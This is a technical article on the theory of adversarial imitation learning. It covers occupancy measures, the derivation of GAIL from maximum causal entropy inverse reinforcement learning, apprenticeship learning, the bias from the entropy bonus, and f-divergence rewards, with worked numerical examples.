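# Theoretical guarantees of adversarial imitation learning

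## Learning from demonstrations without a reward signal

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a machine-learning agent, such as a robot controller, to behave like an expert from recordings of the expert. A second model, usually a classifier, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the recordings, and the agent earns more reward the harder the two are to tell apart. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL. The approach suits tasks that people can demonstrate but struggle to specify as a numerical reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives robotic grasping as an example. The theory of these methods consists largely of bounds on how much of the true reward the learner loses, even though it never sees that reward.

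### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r for each state and action. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from step 1 to the last step H, called the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and V(π) is the policy's expected return. Some works use an infinite horizon and weight the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. These weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 behaves roughly like a horizon of 100 steps.

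Much of the theory works with a policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair. In the step-by-step form used by Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, d_h(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

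V(π) = Σ d_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a), over all steps h, states s and actions a.

The identity holds because the expected reward at step h is the average of r_h under d_h, and expectations add.

For example, suppose that at each of three steps a car is either in its lane or on the verge, and that it starts in the lane. Steering in the lane keeps it there, and coasting in the lane puts it on the verge. Steering on the verge returns it to the lane with probability 0.5. The policy steers with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2 in the lane, and always steers on the verge.

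At step 1 the car is certainly in the lane, so it steers with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2. At step 2 it is in the lane with probability 0.8 and on the verge with probability 0.2. The probability that it is in the lane and steers is therefore 0.64, and the probability that it is in the lane and coasts is 0.16. At step 3 it is in the lane with probability 0.74, which is the 0.64 from steering plus half of the 0.2 from the verge. It is on the verge with probability 0.26, which is the 0.16 from coasting plus the other half.

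| Step | Lane, steer | Lane, coast | Verge, steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
| Total | 2.032 | 0.508 | 0.460 |

Suppose the reward is 1 for each step in the lane and 0 for each step on the verge. The expected return is 2.032 + 0.508 = 2.54. Averaging the return over the possible trajectories gives the same answer. The car stays in the lane throughout with probability 0.64 (return 3), leaves it only at the last step with probability 0.16 (return 2), leaves and comes back with probability 0.1 (return 2), and leaves and stays out with probability 0.1 (return 1).

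The table also contains the policy. At step 3, dividing 0.592 by the lane's total of 0.74 gives the steering probability of 0.8. Ho and Ermon rely on a more general result from Syed, Bowling and Schapire, that a valid occupancy measure determines its policy, at least in the states the policy reaches. Non-negative numbers form a valid occupancy measure if the probability leaving each state equals the probability entering it. These flow conditions are linear, so many optimisation problems over policies become convex when rewritten over occupancy measures.

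The discounted occupancy measure is defined in two ways. Ho and Ermon sum the discounted visits, so their measure totals 1/(1−γ) and is not strictly a probability distribution. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, multiply the sum by 1−γ to make the total 1. The factor carries over into any bound that uses the measure.

### The learning protocol

The expert policy π_E generates N independent trajectories, and the learner receives their states and actions but no rewards. The learner may then run K episodes of its own in the environment, choosing its actions freely and observing the resulting states, again without rewards. It may not query the expert further. Ho and Ermon work in this setting, and Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) define it formally in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

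The protocol permits any amount of interaction, but the amount a method needs still matters. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as many environment samples as a reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train their experts from the true reward. Theoretical results therefore often give separate numbers for N and K.

Theorems differ in what they assume about the expert. Foster and colleagues allow any expert policy and stress that it need not be optimal. Xu and colleagues (2022) assume a deterministic expert to simplify the analysis. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a "soft-optimal" expert, which favours actions with high long-run value but keeps some randomness.

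Two other protocols are useful for comparison: offline imitation, where the learner has only the N trajectories, and interactive imitation, where it can ask the expert what to do in states it chooses. The standard interactive algorithm is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels every visited state with the correct action, and the learner adds these labels to its data and retrains on all of it. In an unfamiliar state, a GAIL learner has to find out by trial which actions bring its behaviour closer to the expert's, whereas a DAgger learner can ask the expert. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation algorithms by whether they need access to the environment and whether they need an expert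 they can query.

| Family | Runs episodes in the environment | Queries the expert during training |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | No |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | Yes | No |
| Interactive imitation (DAgger) | Yes | Yes |

The word "online" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Foster and colleagues use it for methods that query the expert, so when they compare offline and online imitation, they are comparing cloning with DAgger and its relatives. Li and colleagues use it for methods that interact with the environment, including GAIL. A theorem that querying the expert brings no benefit over cloning therefore does not show whether interacting with the environment helps.

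In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) also study an idealised setting in which the learner knows the transition probabilities and the starting distribution exactly. The learner can therefore compute the occupancy measure of any policy without running it. It doesn't need to explore, so the remaining question is how many demonstrations it needs.

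### Cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and the GAIL loop

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. In its maximum-likelihood form, the learner picks the policy that maximises the sum of log π_h(a | s) over all state-action pairs in the demonstrations. In a tabular problem, this policy matches the expert's empirical action frequencies in every state that occurs in the data. The objective does not constrain the policy in other states, and the learner's errors can compound once it drifts into them. Cloning needs no interaction with the environment, and its training is as stable as that of any classifier.

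Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. Burnwal and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because many rewards can explain one policy and several optimal policies can explain the same demonstrations. In the extreme case of a constant reward, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Maximum causal entropy methods reduce the ambiguity among policies by preferring the one with the most random actions, other things being equal. Classical algorithms also require a lot of computation, because they must solve a reinforcement learning problem again each time they adjust the reward.

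Adversarial imitation turns the search for a reward into a game. In the formulation that Li and colleagues give, the learner solves

min over π, max over r in R, of V_r(π_E) − V_r(π),

where V_r is the expected return under reward r and R is the reward class, the set of rewards open to the adversary. The adversary picks the reward on which the learner falls furthest behind the expert, and the learner changes its policy to close that gap. GAIL plays a version of this game with a classifier in the adversary's role. Ho and Ermon derive it from inverse reinforcement learning by a duality argument.

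In each round of GAIL, the learner runs its current policy to collect trajectories. The discriminator, a neural network with output D(s, a) between 0 and 1, then takes a gradient step that raises the average of log D on the learner's state-action pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the expert's, so that D comes to estimate the probability that a pair is the learner's. The reward is −log D(s, a), which is highest for behaviour that looks like the expert's. With natural logarithms, D = 0.9 gives a reward of about 0.11, D = 0.5 gives 0.69 and D = 0.1 gives 2.30. The policy then takes one step of trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. An optional bonus for causal entropy keeps the policy random. GAIL takes less computation than classical inverse reinforcement learning because it doesn't solve an inner problem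 to completion in each round.

Papers differ on whether the classifier's output is high for the learner or the expert. In Ho and Ermon's paper, the output D is high for the learner, and the policy minimises the cost log D. Burnwal and colleagues make the output c high for the expert's pairs and use the reward log c − log(1 − c).

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder locomotion tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at nearly every dataset size. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple arm-control task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. These results are for particular neural networks and tasks and don't imply a bound on performance for others.

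### The imitation gap and the scale of rewards

The usual measure of success is the imitation gap, V(π_E) − V(π), measured under the true reward. Foster and colleagues call it regret, and Rajaraman and colleagues suboptimality. In the car example, an expert that always steers stays in the lane and earns a return of 3, so the policy in the table has a gap of 0.46. The gap can be negative, because a learner can outperform a suboptimal expert. It also depends on which demonstrations the expert produced, so theorems bound either its average over datasets or its value with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure probability.

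The most common convention is that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Over a horizon of H steps, both the return and the imitation gap can then be as large as H, so any bound above H is trivial. The bounds below use this scale unless stated otherwise. Swamy and colleagues use rewards from −1 to 1, and they write T for the horizon and H for a measure of how easily the expert recovers from a mistake.

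Capping the whole return at 1, as Li and colleagues do, is a more consequential departure. To convert per-step results to their scale, they replace the target accuracy ε by Hε. A requirement of order H² log|R|/ε² demonstrations then becomes log|R|/ε², which does not depend on the horizon. A requirement of order |S|H²/ε, where |S| is the number of states, becomes |S|H/ε. The conversion removes two powers of H from the first bound and one from the second because the first scales as 1/ε² and the second as 1/ε. A gap described as "horizon-free" on the capped scale can therefore be the same result as one described as "linear in H" on the per-step scale. Foster and colleagues avoid the choice by letting the return range up to a parameter R (a number, not the reward class), which is at most H under per-step scaling.

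The capped scale comes from a debate in reinforcement learning about whether long tasks are inherently harder or merely have larger returns. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) assumes non-negative rewards that total at most 1 per episode and obtains a sample complexity that grows only logarithmically with H. The cap also allows the entire reward of 1 to come at a single step, such as the end of a game. Dividing per-step rewards by H limits each step's reward to 1/H, so a bound converted from the per-step convention does not automatically cover that case.

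### What a guarantee has to settle

A bound on the imitation gap of an adversarial method depends on several factors, including whether a policy that solved the game perfectly would do well under the true reward. This depends on the reward class. Ho and Ermon point out that earlier methods with narrow reward classes can fail to produce expert-like policies even at their optimum, because the class may contain no reward that explains the expert's behavior.

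Finite data may also be insufficient to estimate the target. In a large environment, N trajectories miss most state-action pairs, and a learner that matched the sample exactly would have to avoid every pair missing from the sample.

Training may also fail to reach the solution. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a common failure in which the discriminator becomes overconfident early and gives poor transitions near-perfect scores, causing spikes in reward that destabilise the policy. Xu and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate the effects of data and training. Their bound for a tabular problem with |A| actions has a term of order H√(|S||A|/N), up to logarithms, that only more demonstrations can reduce. The other terms come from the initial reward, the initial policy and the size of the policy updates, and they shrink with more rounds of training if the step size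 is suitable.

Matching the expert's behavior does not guarantee recovering the true reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the two separately, with one error for the distance between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions and another for the distance between the true and estimated reward parameters. Xu and colleagues note that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the environment is not enough to recover the original reward.

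## How GAIL is derived from inverse reinforcement learning

GAIL's objective comes from inverse reinforcement learning, although its training loop never produces a finished reward function. Ho and Ermon start from a slow two-stage procedure that infers a reward function from the expert and then trains a policy on it. They prove that the resulting policy also solves a minimisation problem that does not require inferring a reward function first, so a learner can work on that problem directly.

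The derivation uses a cost c(s, a), which is the negative of a reward, and an infinite horizon with discount factor γ. E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of policy π.

### Inferring a cost with maximum causal entropy

For the first stage, Ho and Ermon adopt maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method due to Brian Ziebart and colleagues. The causal entropy of a policy is

Ent(π) = E_π[−log π(a | s)],

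with the same discounting as for costs. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) glosses it as the "amount of options" that the policy has in each state, on average. The word "causal" means that an action may depend on past states but not on later parts of the trajectory, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains.

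The reinforcement learning stage takes a cost function and returns

RL(c) = the policy that minimises E_π[c] − Ent(π).

In a problem with one state, two actions and one step, the minimising policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−c), so costs of 0 and 2.197 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the entropy term, the policy would always take the lower-cost action, and no cost function could make an expert's mix of the two actions the only optimal policy.

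Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way. It returns the cost function c that maximises

[min over π of (E_π[c] − Ent(π))] − E_{π_E}[c] − ψ(c).

The first two terms together are large when the expert's cost is low compared with the best combination of cost and entropy that any policy can reach. The last term is a convex regularizer ψ, which penalises some cost functions and can rule others out by assigning them an infinite value. Ho and Ermon include it because a search over all possible cost functions easily overfits a finite dataset.

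In the one-state problem, suppose the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.9. Set ψ to zero and fix the cost of action 1 at 0. The objective is −0.693 if action 2 also costs 0, and −0.507 if it costs 5. The objective reaches its maximum of −0.325 when action 2 costs 2.197, and reinforcement learning on that cost returns the expert's probabilities. Adding the same constant to both costs does not change the objective, so the inferred cost is not unique even in this simple problem.

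### Replacing policies with occupancy measures

Expected cost is not a convex function of the policy, because early actions affect which states the policy reaches later. In the car example from the previous section, always steering earns a return of 3, and always coasting in the lane earns 1.5. A policy that steers or coasts in the lane with equal probability earns 2.0, which is less than their average of 2.25. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures instead gives a return of 2.25.

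Ho and Ermon therefore optimise over occupancy measures. They write ρ_π(s, a) for the expected discounted number of visits to a state-action pair, so that E_π[c] = Σ ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a) is linear in ρ_π. This substitution works only if every candidate ρ belongs to some policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that it does whenever ρ is non-negative and satisfies the Bellman flow constraints

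Σ_a ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′), for every state s.

Here p₀ is the starting distribution and P gives the transition probabilities. The left side counts visits to s, and the right side counts the ways of getting there. The theorem (Proposition 3.1 in Ho and Ermon's paper) is that any such ρ is the occupancy measure of the policy π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′), and of no other policy.

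To prove it, Syed and colleagues multiply each flow constraint by π(a | s), which gives one linear equation per state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · [p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)].

They then hold π fixed and treat ρ as the unknown. The occupancy measure of π solves this system, because every visit either happens at the start or follows another visit. The system has only one solution, because γ is below 1, which makes each diagonal entry of the coefficient matrix larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its column. The original ρ also solves the system, so it must be the occupancy measure of π. "No other policy" applies only to behaviour in visited states, because the formula for π is undefined elsewhere.

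Causal entropy can also be written in terms of ρ:

Ent(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s, a) log(ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′)).

Ho and Ermon use the log-sum inequality to show that this function is strictly concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two different occupancy measures is strictly higher than the same mixture of their entropies. The proof below relies on this strictness to guarantee a unique solution.

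### The equivalence theorem

The theorem uses the convex conjugate of the regularizer,

ψ*(x) = the largest value over c of Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) − ψ(c),

or the least upper bound if no c attains it. Let x be the difference ρ_π − ρ_E between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Then ψ*(x) is the largest excess cost that any cost function can assign to the learner, after subtracting the penalty ψ. If ψ(c) is half the sum of the squared costs, for example, then ψ*(x) is half the sum of the squared differences in occupancy.

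Proposition 3.2 states that reinforcement learning after ψ-regularized inverse reinforcement learning returns the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − Ent(π).

The proof studies a single function of an occupancy measure and a cost,

L(ρ, c) = −Ent(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ (ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a).

For a fixed ρ, maximising L over c turns the last two terms into ψ*(ρ − ρ_E). The objective in the proposition is therefore the maximum of L over c, and the policy minimises it. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the order, choosing c to maximise the minimum of L over ρ.

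By a minimax theorem, the order of minimisation and maximisation does not affect the value, because L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the valid occupancy measures form a compact convex set. The cost c̃ from inverse reinforcement learning and the solution ρ_A of the proposition's problem therefore form a saddle point of L, so ρ_A minimises L(ρ, c̃) over ρ. The reinforcement learning stage minimises the same function up to a constant, since ψ(c̃) and the expert's cost are constant once c̃ is fixed. L is strictly convex in ρ, so the minimiser is unique and the two-stage procedure also ends at ρ_A.

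The uniqueness step is harder with several interacting agents. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) extends the proposition to games in which each agent has its own reward. The reinforcement learning stage then searches for a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The set of equilibria need not be convex, so the theorem has to assume a unique solution.

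### Exact matching, with costs as dual variables

The simplest regularizer is a constant, which treats all cost functions alike. If the learner visits any state-action pair more or less often than the expert, some cost function makes the difference between their expected costs arbitrarily large. Apart from an additive constant, ψ* is therefore zero when the occupancy measures are equal and infinite otherwise. This gives Corollary 3.2.1, which states that without cost regularization, the learned policy has exactly the expert's occupancy measure.

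Ho and Ermon prove the corollary separately, by Lagrangian duality. They consider the problem

minimise −Ent(ρ), subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every s and a.

The Lagrangian method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. With c(s, a) as the multipliers, the Lagrangian is

−Ent(ρ) + Σ c(s, a)(ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)),

which is the objective of inverse reinforcement learning in occupancy form. Inferring the cost therefore solves the dual problem, and training on that cost recovers the solution of the original, or primal, problem. Strong duality ensures that the two problems have the same optimal value, and strict convexity ensures that the optimal multipliers determine a single ρ. The constraints force this ρ to be ρ_E.

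Only one occupancy measure satisfies the constraints, so the entropy term does not affect which one is selected. In the second stage, however, the entropy term makes the policy unique once the costs are fixed. In the one-state example, the cost gap of 2.197 exactly offsets the entropy term's pull towards equal probabilities, so the policy stays at 0.9.

The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to the multiplier c(s, a) is ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a), so an algorithm that ascends the dual objective raises the cost of pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of pairs it visits less often. Ho and Ermon interpret classical algorithms such as Ziebart's as this kind of dual ascent. These algorithms are slow because each cost update requires a full reinforcement learning run. The argument does not guarantee that the final costs equal the expert's true costs.

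The corollary also assumes that some finite cost function attains the maximum. This fails for a deterministic expert, even in the one-state problem. If the expert always takes action 1, the objective rises towards 0 without reaching it as the cost of action 2 grows. The resulting policy gets closer to the expert's as the gap between the two costs widens, but matches it exactly only in the limit.

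Ho and Ermon consider the constant regularizer impractical because it imposes one constraint for every state-action pair and prevents the learned policy from visiting any pair missing from a finite sample of expert data. They therefore look for a regularizer that gradually penalises differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures.

### Apprenticeship learning and cost classes that are too small

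One alternative is to allow only cost functions from a chosen class C. The matching regularizer is 0 for costs in C and infinite for all others, and its conjugate is

max over c in C of E_π[c] − E_{π_E}[c].

Proposition 3.2 then gives the objective of apprenticeship learning, an older family of methods, plus an entropy bonus. Multiplying every cost in the class C by a large number makes the bonus matter less, and in the limit the objective becomes the original one without the bonus.

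*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. It summarises a policy π by its feature expectations μ(π), the expected discounted total of each feature. In the cost formulation, C contains the weighted sums of these features whose weight vector has Euclidean length at most 1. The worst-case weights point along the difference between μ(π) and the expert's μ(π_E), so the objective equals the Euclidean distance between them.

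Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert most clearly outperforms all previous policies, then trains a new policy on the reward they define. When the learned policy's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's for any true reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. The guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and does not require recovering the true reward. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is of the order of the largest approximation error.

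Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also implies that a learner that matches a poor expert's features will perform about as poorly. They restrict the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to 1, which assumes that more of each feature is better. The adversary's best response puts all the weight on a single feature, so the learner maximises its smallest advantage over the expert across all features, or, in terms of costs, minimises its largest excess over the expert. Copying the expert achieves an advantage of zero, but in some problems another policy is better on every feature, and the learner then partly ignores the expert.

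Syed and colleagues solve this game as a linear program over occupancy measures, and compare this method with the earlier game-playing algorithm in a driving simulator. One expert drove fast but collided with other cars and left the road. Both methods outperformed this expert because they did not reproduce its behaviour. Averaged over random weightings of speed, collisions and staying on the road, the expert's policy had a value of 8.25, compared with 9.83 for the game-playing algorithm's policy and 8.84 for the linear program's.

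Departing from the expert can also produce a worse policy. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle and the expert goes left half the time and right half the time. Let the only feature be sideways displacement, equal to −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and +1 for right. The expert's average displacement is 0. A robot that always drives straight into the obstacle also averages 0, so the two policies have equal cost under every cost function in the class. With the entropy bonus, the robot picks each direction with probability one third, so it still hits the obstacle a third of the time. The true cost, which is high only for going straight, is not a multiple of displacement. Adding the square of the displacement as a second feature solves the problem, because the expert's average square is 1 and only a policy that never goes straight can match it.

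Ho and Ermon describe apprenticeship learning as encoding the expert as a cost function in C and then decoding a policy from it, so a poor encoding gives a poor policy. Their experiments fit this account. With four demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, feature matching scored 3,572 and the expert 3,571. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert's score of 9,575, but feature matching scored only 5,093 with 80 demonstrations and 5,192 with 240. Tripling the data barely helped, as expected if the cost class was the limit, although optimisation difficulties could also have contributed.

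### Deriving GAIL's Jensen-Shannon objective

GAIL uses a regularizer that allows any cost function with negative values everywhere:

ψ_GA(c) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) g(c(s, a)), where g(x) = −x − log(1 − e^x) for x < 0.

The regularizer is infinite for non-negative costs. The function g is smallest at x = −log 2. It rises without limit as x approaches zero from below, and roughly in proportion to −x when x is very negative. The penalty is weighted by how often the expert visits each state-action pair, so it adapts to the demonstrations, unlike a fixed cost class.

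To find the conjugate, substitute ψ_GA into the definition with x = ρ_π − ρ_E. For each state-action pair, the quantity to maximise is

(ρ_π − ρ_E)c + ρ_E c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c).

The linear term in g cancels the expert's cost. Now write D = e^c, which lies between 0 and 1 because c is negative. Summing over pairs gives

ψ*_GA(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D of Σ [ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D)].

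This is the objective of the discriminator, with outputs near 1 for the learner. The cost is c = log D, so the reward is the −log D of the GAIL loop. The maximisation splits into a separate problem for each pair, and setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_π/D = ρ_E/(1 − D), hence

D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a)).

Let m be the average of the two occupancy measures. Putting the optimal D back into the objective, and using ρ_π + ρ_E = 2m, gives

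Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / 2m) + Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / 2m) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m) − constant.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The constant is 2 log 2 times the total of an occupancy measure, which is 1/(1−γ) here, and it does not affect the best policy. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two KL terms the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The more common definition averages the terms, so their quantity is twice the usual one, or 2·JS. GAIL's objective is then to minimise

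2·JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λ·Ent(π),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the entropy bonus.

Ho and Ermon prove that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss yields a regularizer whose conjugate is the negative of the lowest achievable classification error under that loss. Each such loss gives an imitation method that minimises a corresponding divergence between occupancy measures, and the logistic loss gives GAIL.

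### How the entropy bonus shifts the solution

Ho and Ermon write that GAIL "can imitate expert policies exactly". This is correct at λ = 0, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. For any positive λ, the exact minimiser differs from the expert unless the expert already has the highest possible entropy. If every state has the same number of actions, such an expert chooses uniformly among the actions in every state it visits.

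When the policy matches the expert exactly, a small change of size δ raises the divergence only in proportion to δ², but it can raise the entropy in proportion to δ. A small enough step towards randomness therefore always improves the objective. This also holds when the expert never takes some action, because the entropy then rises faster than in proportion to δ, while the divergence rises at most in proportion to δ.

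In the one-state problem, let p be the learner's probability of action 1 and let the expert's be 0.9. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

log(p/(p + 0.9)) − log((1 − p)/(1.1 − p)) + λ log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.

The first two terms are the discriminator's costs, log D, for actions 1 and 2. Solving numerically gives the following values.

| λ | Learner's probability of action 1 | Optimal D, action 1 | Optimal D, action 2 |
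|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.859 | 0.488 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.419 | 0.778 |

At λ = 1, the learner takes action 2 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.1. More data or longer training would not help, because the calculation already uses the expert's exact probabilities and the exact minimum. Repeating the step with discounting multiplies both terms by 1/(1−γ) and leaves the table unchanged. For an expert that always takes action 1, the learner's probability of taking action 1 is 0.999 at λ = 0.1 and 0.707 at λ = 1.

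The constant regularizer avoids this bias because its costs can take any value. When λ = 1, the learner stays at 0.9 only if action 2 costs 2.197 more than action 1. GAIL's discriminator cannot maintain that gap, because once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for both actions and the costs are equal. Some finite penalties also preserve exact matching. For example, if costs can range from −α to α, the conjugate is α times the sum of absolute differences in occupancy, which rises in proportion to δ near a match. In the one-state problem, the learner then matches the expert exactly as long as α is at least about 1.1λ. The bias in GAIL therefore comes from the smoothness of the Jensen-Shannon divergence at a match.

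Removing the entropy bonus (λ = 0) restores exact matching but undermines Proposition 3.2, whose proof needs the bonus to make the optimal policy unique. Without the bonus, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair that the expert visits. If the expert visits every pair, the final cost is constant and every policy is optimal. Reinforcement learning on that cost could then return any policy, so GAIL's solution is no longer simply the result of this step.

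Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to 0 on every task except Reacher. There, with four demonstrations, λ = 0.001 improved the average score from −67 to −32, a statistically significant difference. In the one-state example, a λ of 0.001 changes the learner's probability by 0.0004, so an entropy bonus of that size could help training with little loss of accuracy. Song and colleagues also set λ to 0 for their exact recovery result, because in a game an agent's causal entropy depends on the other agents' policies.

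### What the theorem assumes

Ho and Ermon prove their results for finite sets of states and actions, which avoids technical questions about compactness. Their experiments use continuous tasks, including a humanoid with 376 observation variables and 17 action variables.

The equivalence also requires ψ to be convex over all cost functions and the policy to range over all stationary policies, which are those that use the same action probabilities in a given state at every time step. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. A network may be unable to represent the average of two cost functions that it can represent, so restricting costs to the network's outputs does not correspond to a convex ψ. The minimax theorem then does not guarantee that inferring the cost before the policy gives the same answer as GAIL's game.

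The proof also compares exact solutions. It assumes a saddle point, where the policy is optimal for the cost and the cost is optimal against the policy. The derivation does not show that GAIL reaches such a point by alternating small steps on the policy and the cost.

The target in every formula is the expert's exact occupancy measure ρ_E, but the learner has only an estimate of it, averaged over N expert trajectories. This estimate usually violates the Bellman flow constraints, so there may be no policy that matches it exactly.

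## What the discriminator measures with finite data

For GAIL's optimal discriminator, D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), the quantity (1 − D)/D equals the density ratio

u(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a),

which is above 1 for pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner. From here on, both occupancy measures total 1.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) splits adversarial methods into two steps on this basis. A classifier estimates u, then a fixed formula, determined by the measure of difference the method minimises, turns u into a reward.

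### f-divergences and the rewards they imply

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio:

D_f(ρ_E, ρ_π) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) f(u(s, a)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For the choices of f below, the divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

If the learner visits a pair slightly more often, the divergence changes at the rate f(u) − u f′(u), so a reward of u f′(u) − f(u) steers the policy towards a lower divergence. The table leaves out additive constants in the reward, which do not affect the best policy when all episodes have the same length.

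| Divergence | f(u) | Reward | u = 1/9 | u = 1 | u = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) | u log u | u | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) | −log u | log u | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(1+u) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared | (u−1)² | u² | 0.01 | 1 | 81 |
| Total variation | ½\|u−1\| | ½ sign(u−1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

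The Jensen-Shannon row is Ho and Ermon's reward, −log D. The reverse KL row is the reward of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later method by Fu, Luo and Levine. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* gives GAIL a different reward, log(u/(1+u)), and observes that it only discourages the learner from exceeding the expert's visits. Chirra and colleagues list that formula as a heuristic variant of GAIL that minimises another, unnamed f-divergence. The two GAIL rewards sum to AIRL's log u. Ho and Ermon's reward is nearly flat where the learner visits far too often, and the variant is nearly flat where the learner visits far too rarely.

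The learner has samples rather than densities, so it cannot evaluate an f-divergence directly. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use a bound that needs only averages:

D_f(ρ_E, ρ_π) ≥ max over φ in Φ of E_{ρ_E}[φ] − E_{ρ_π}[f*(φ)].

f* is the convex conjugate of f, and Φ is the set of functions the discriminator can represent. The bound holds because f(u) is the largest value of tu − f*(t) over all t, and φ(s, a) is one choice of t for each state-action pair. The bound is an equality if Φ contains the function f′(u). For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, substituting φ = log(2(1 − D)) gives GAIL's discriminator objective plus 2 log 2.

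The divergence may be large even when the right-hand side is small, because a better φ may lie outside Φ. Ke and colleagues also prove that the divergence between state-action distributions is at most the divergence between whole trajectories. They argue that the goal should be to match trajectories, in which case the algorithm minimises a lower bound on a lower bound. For reverse KL, the ideal φ is −1/u, which has no lower limit, and they warn that learning it may take exponentially many samples.

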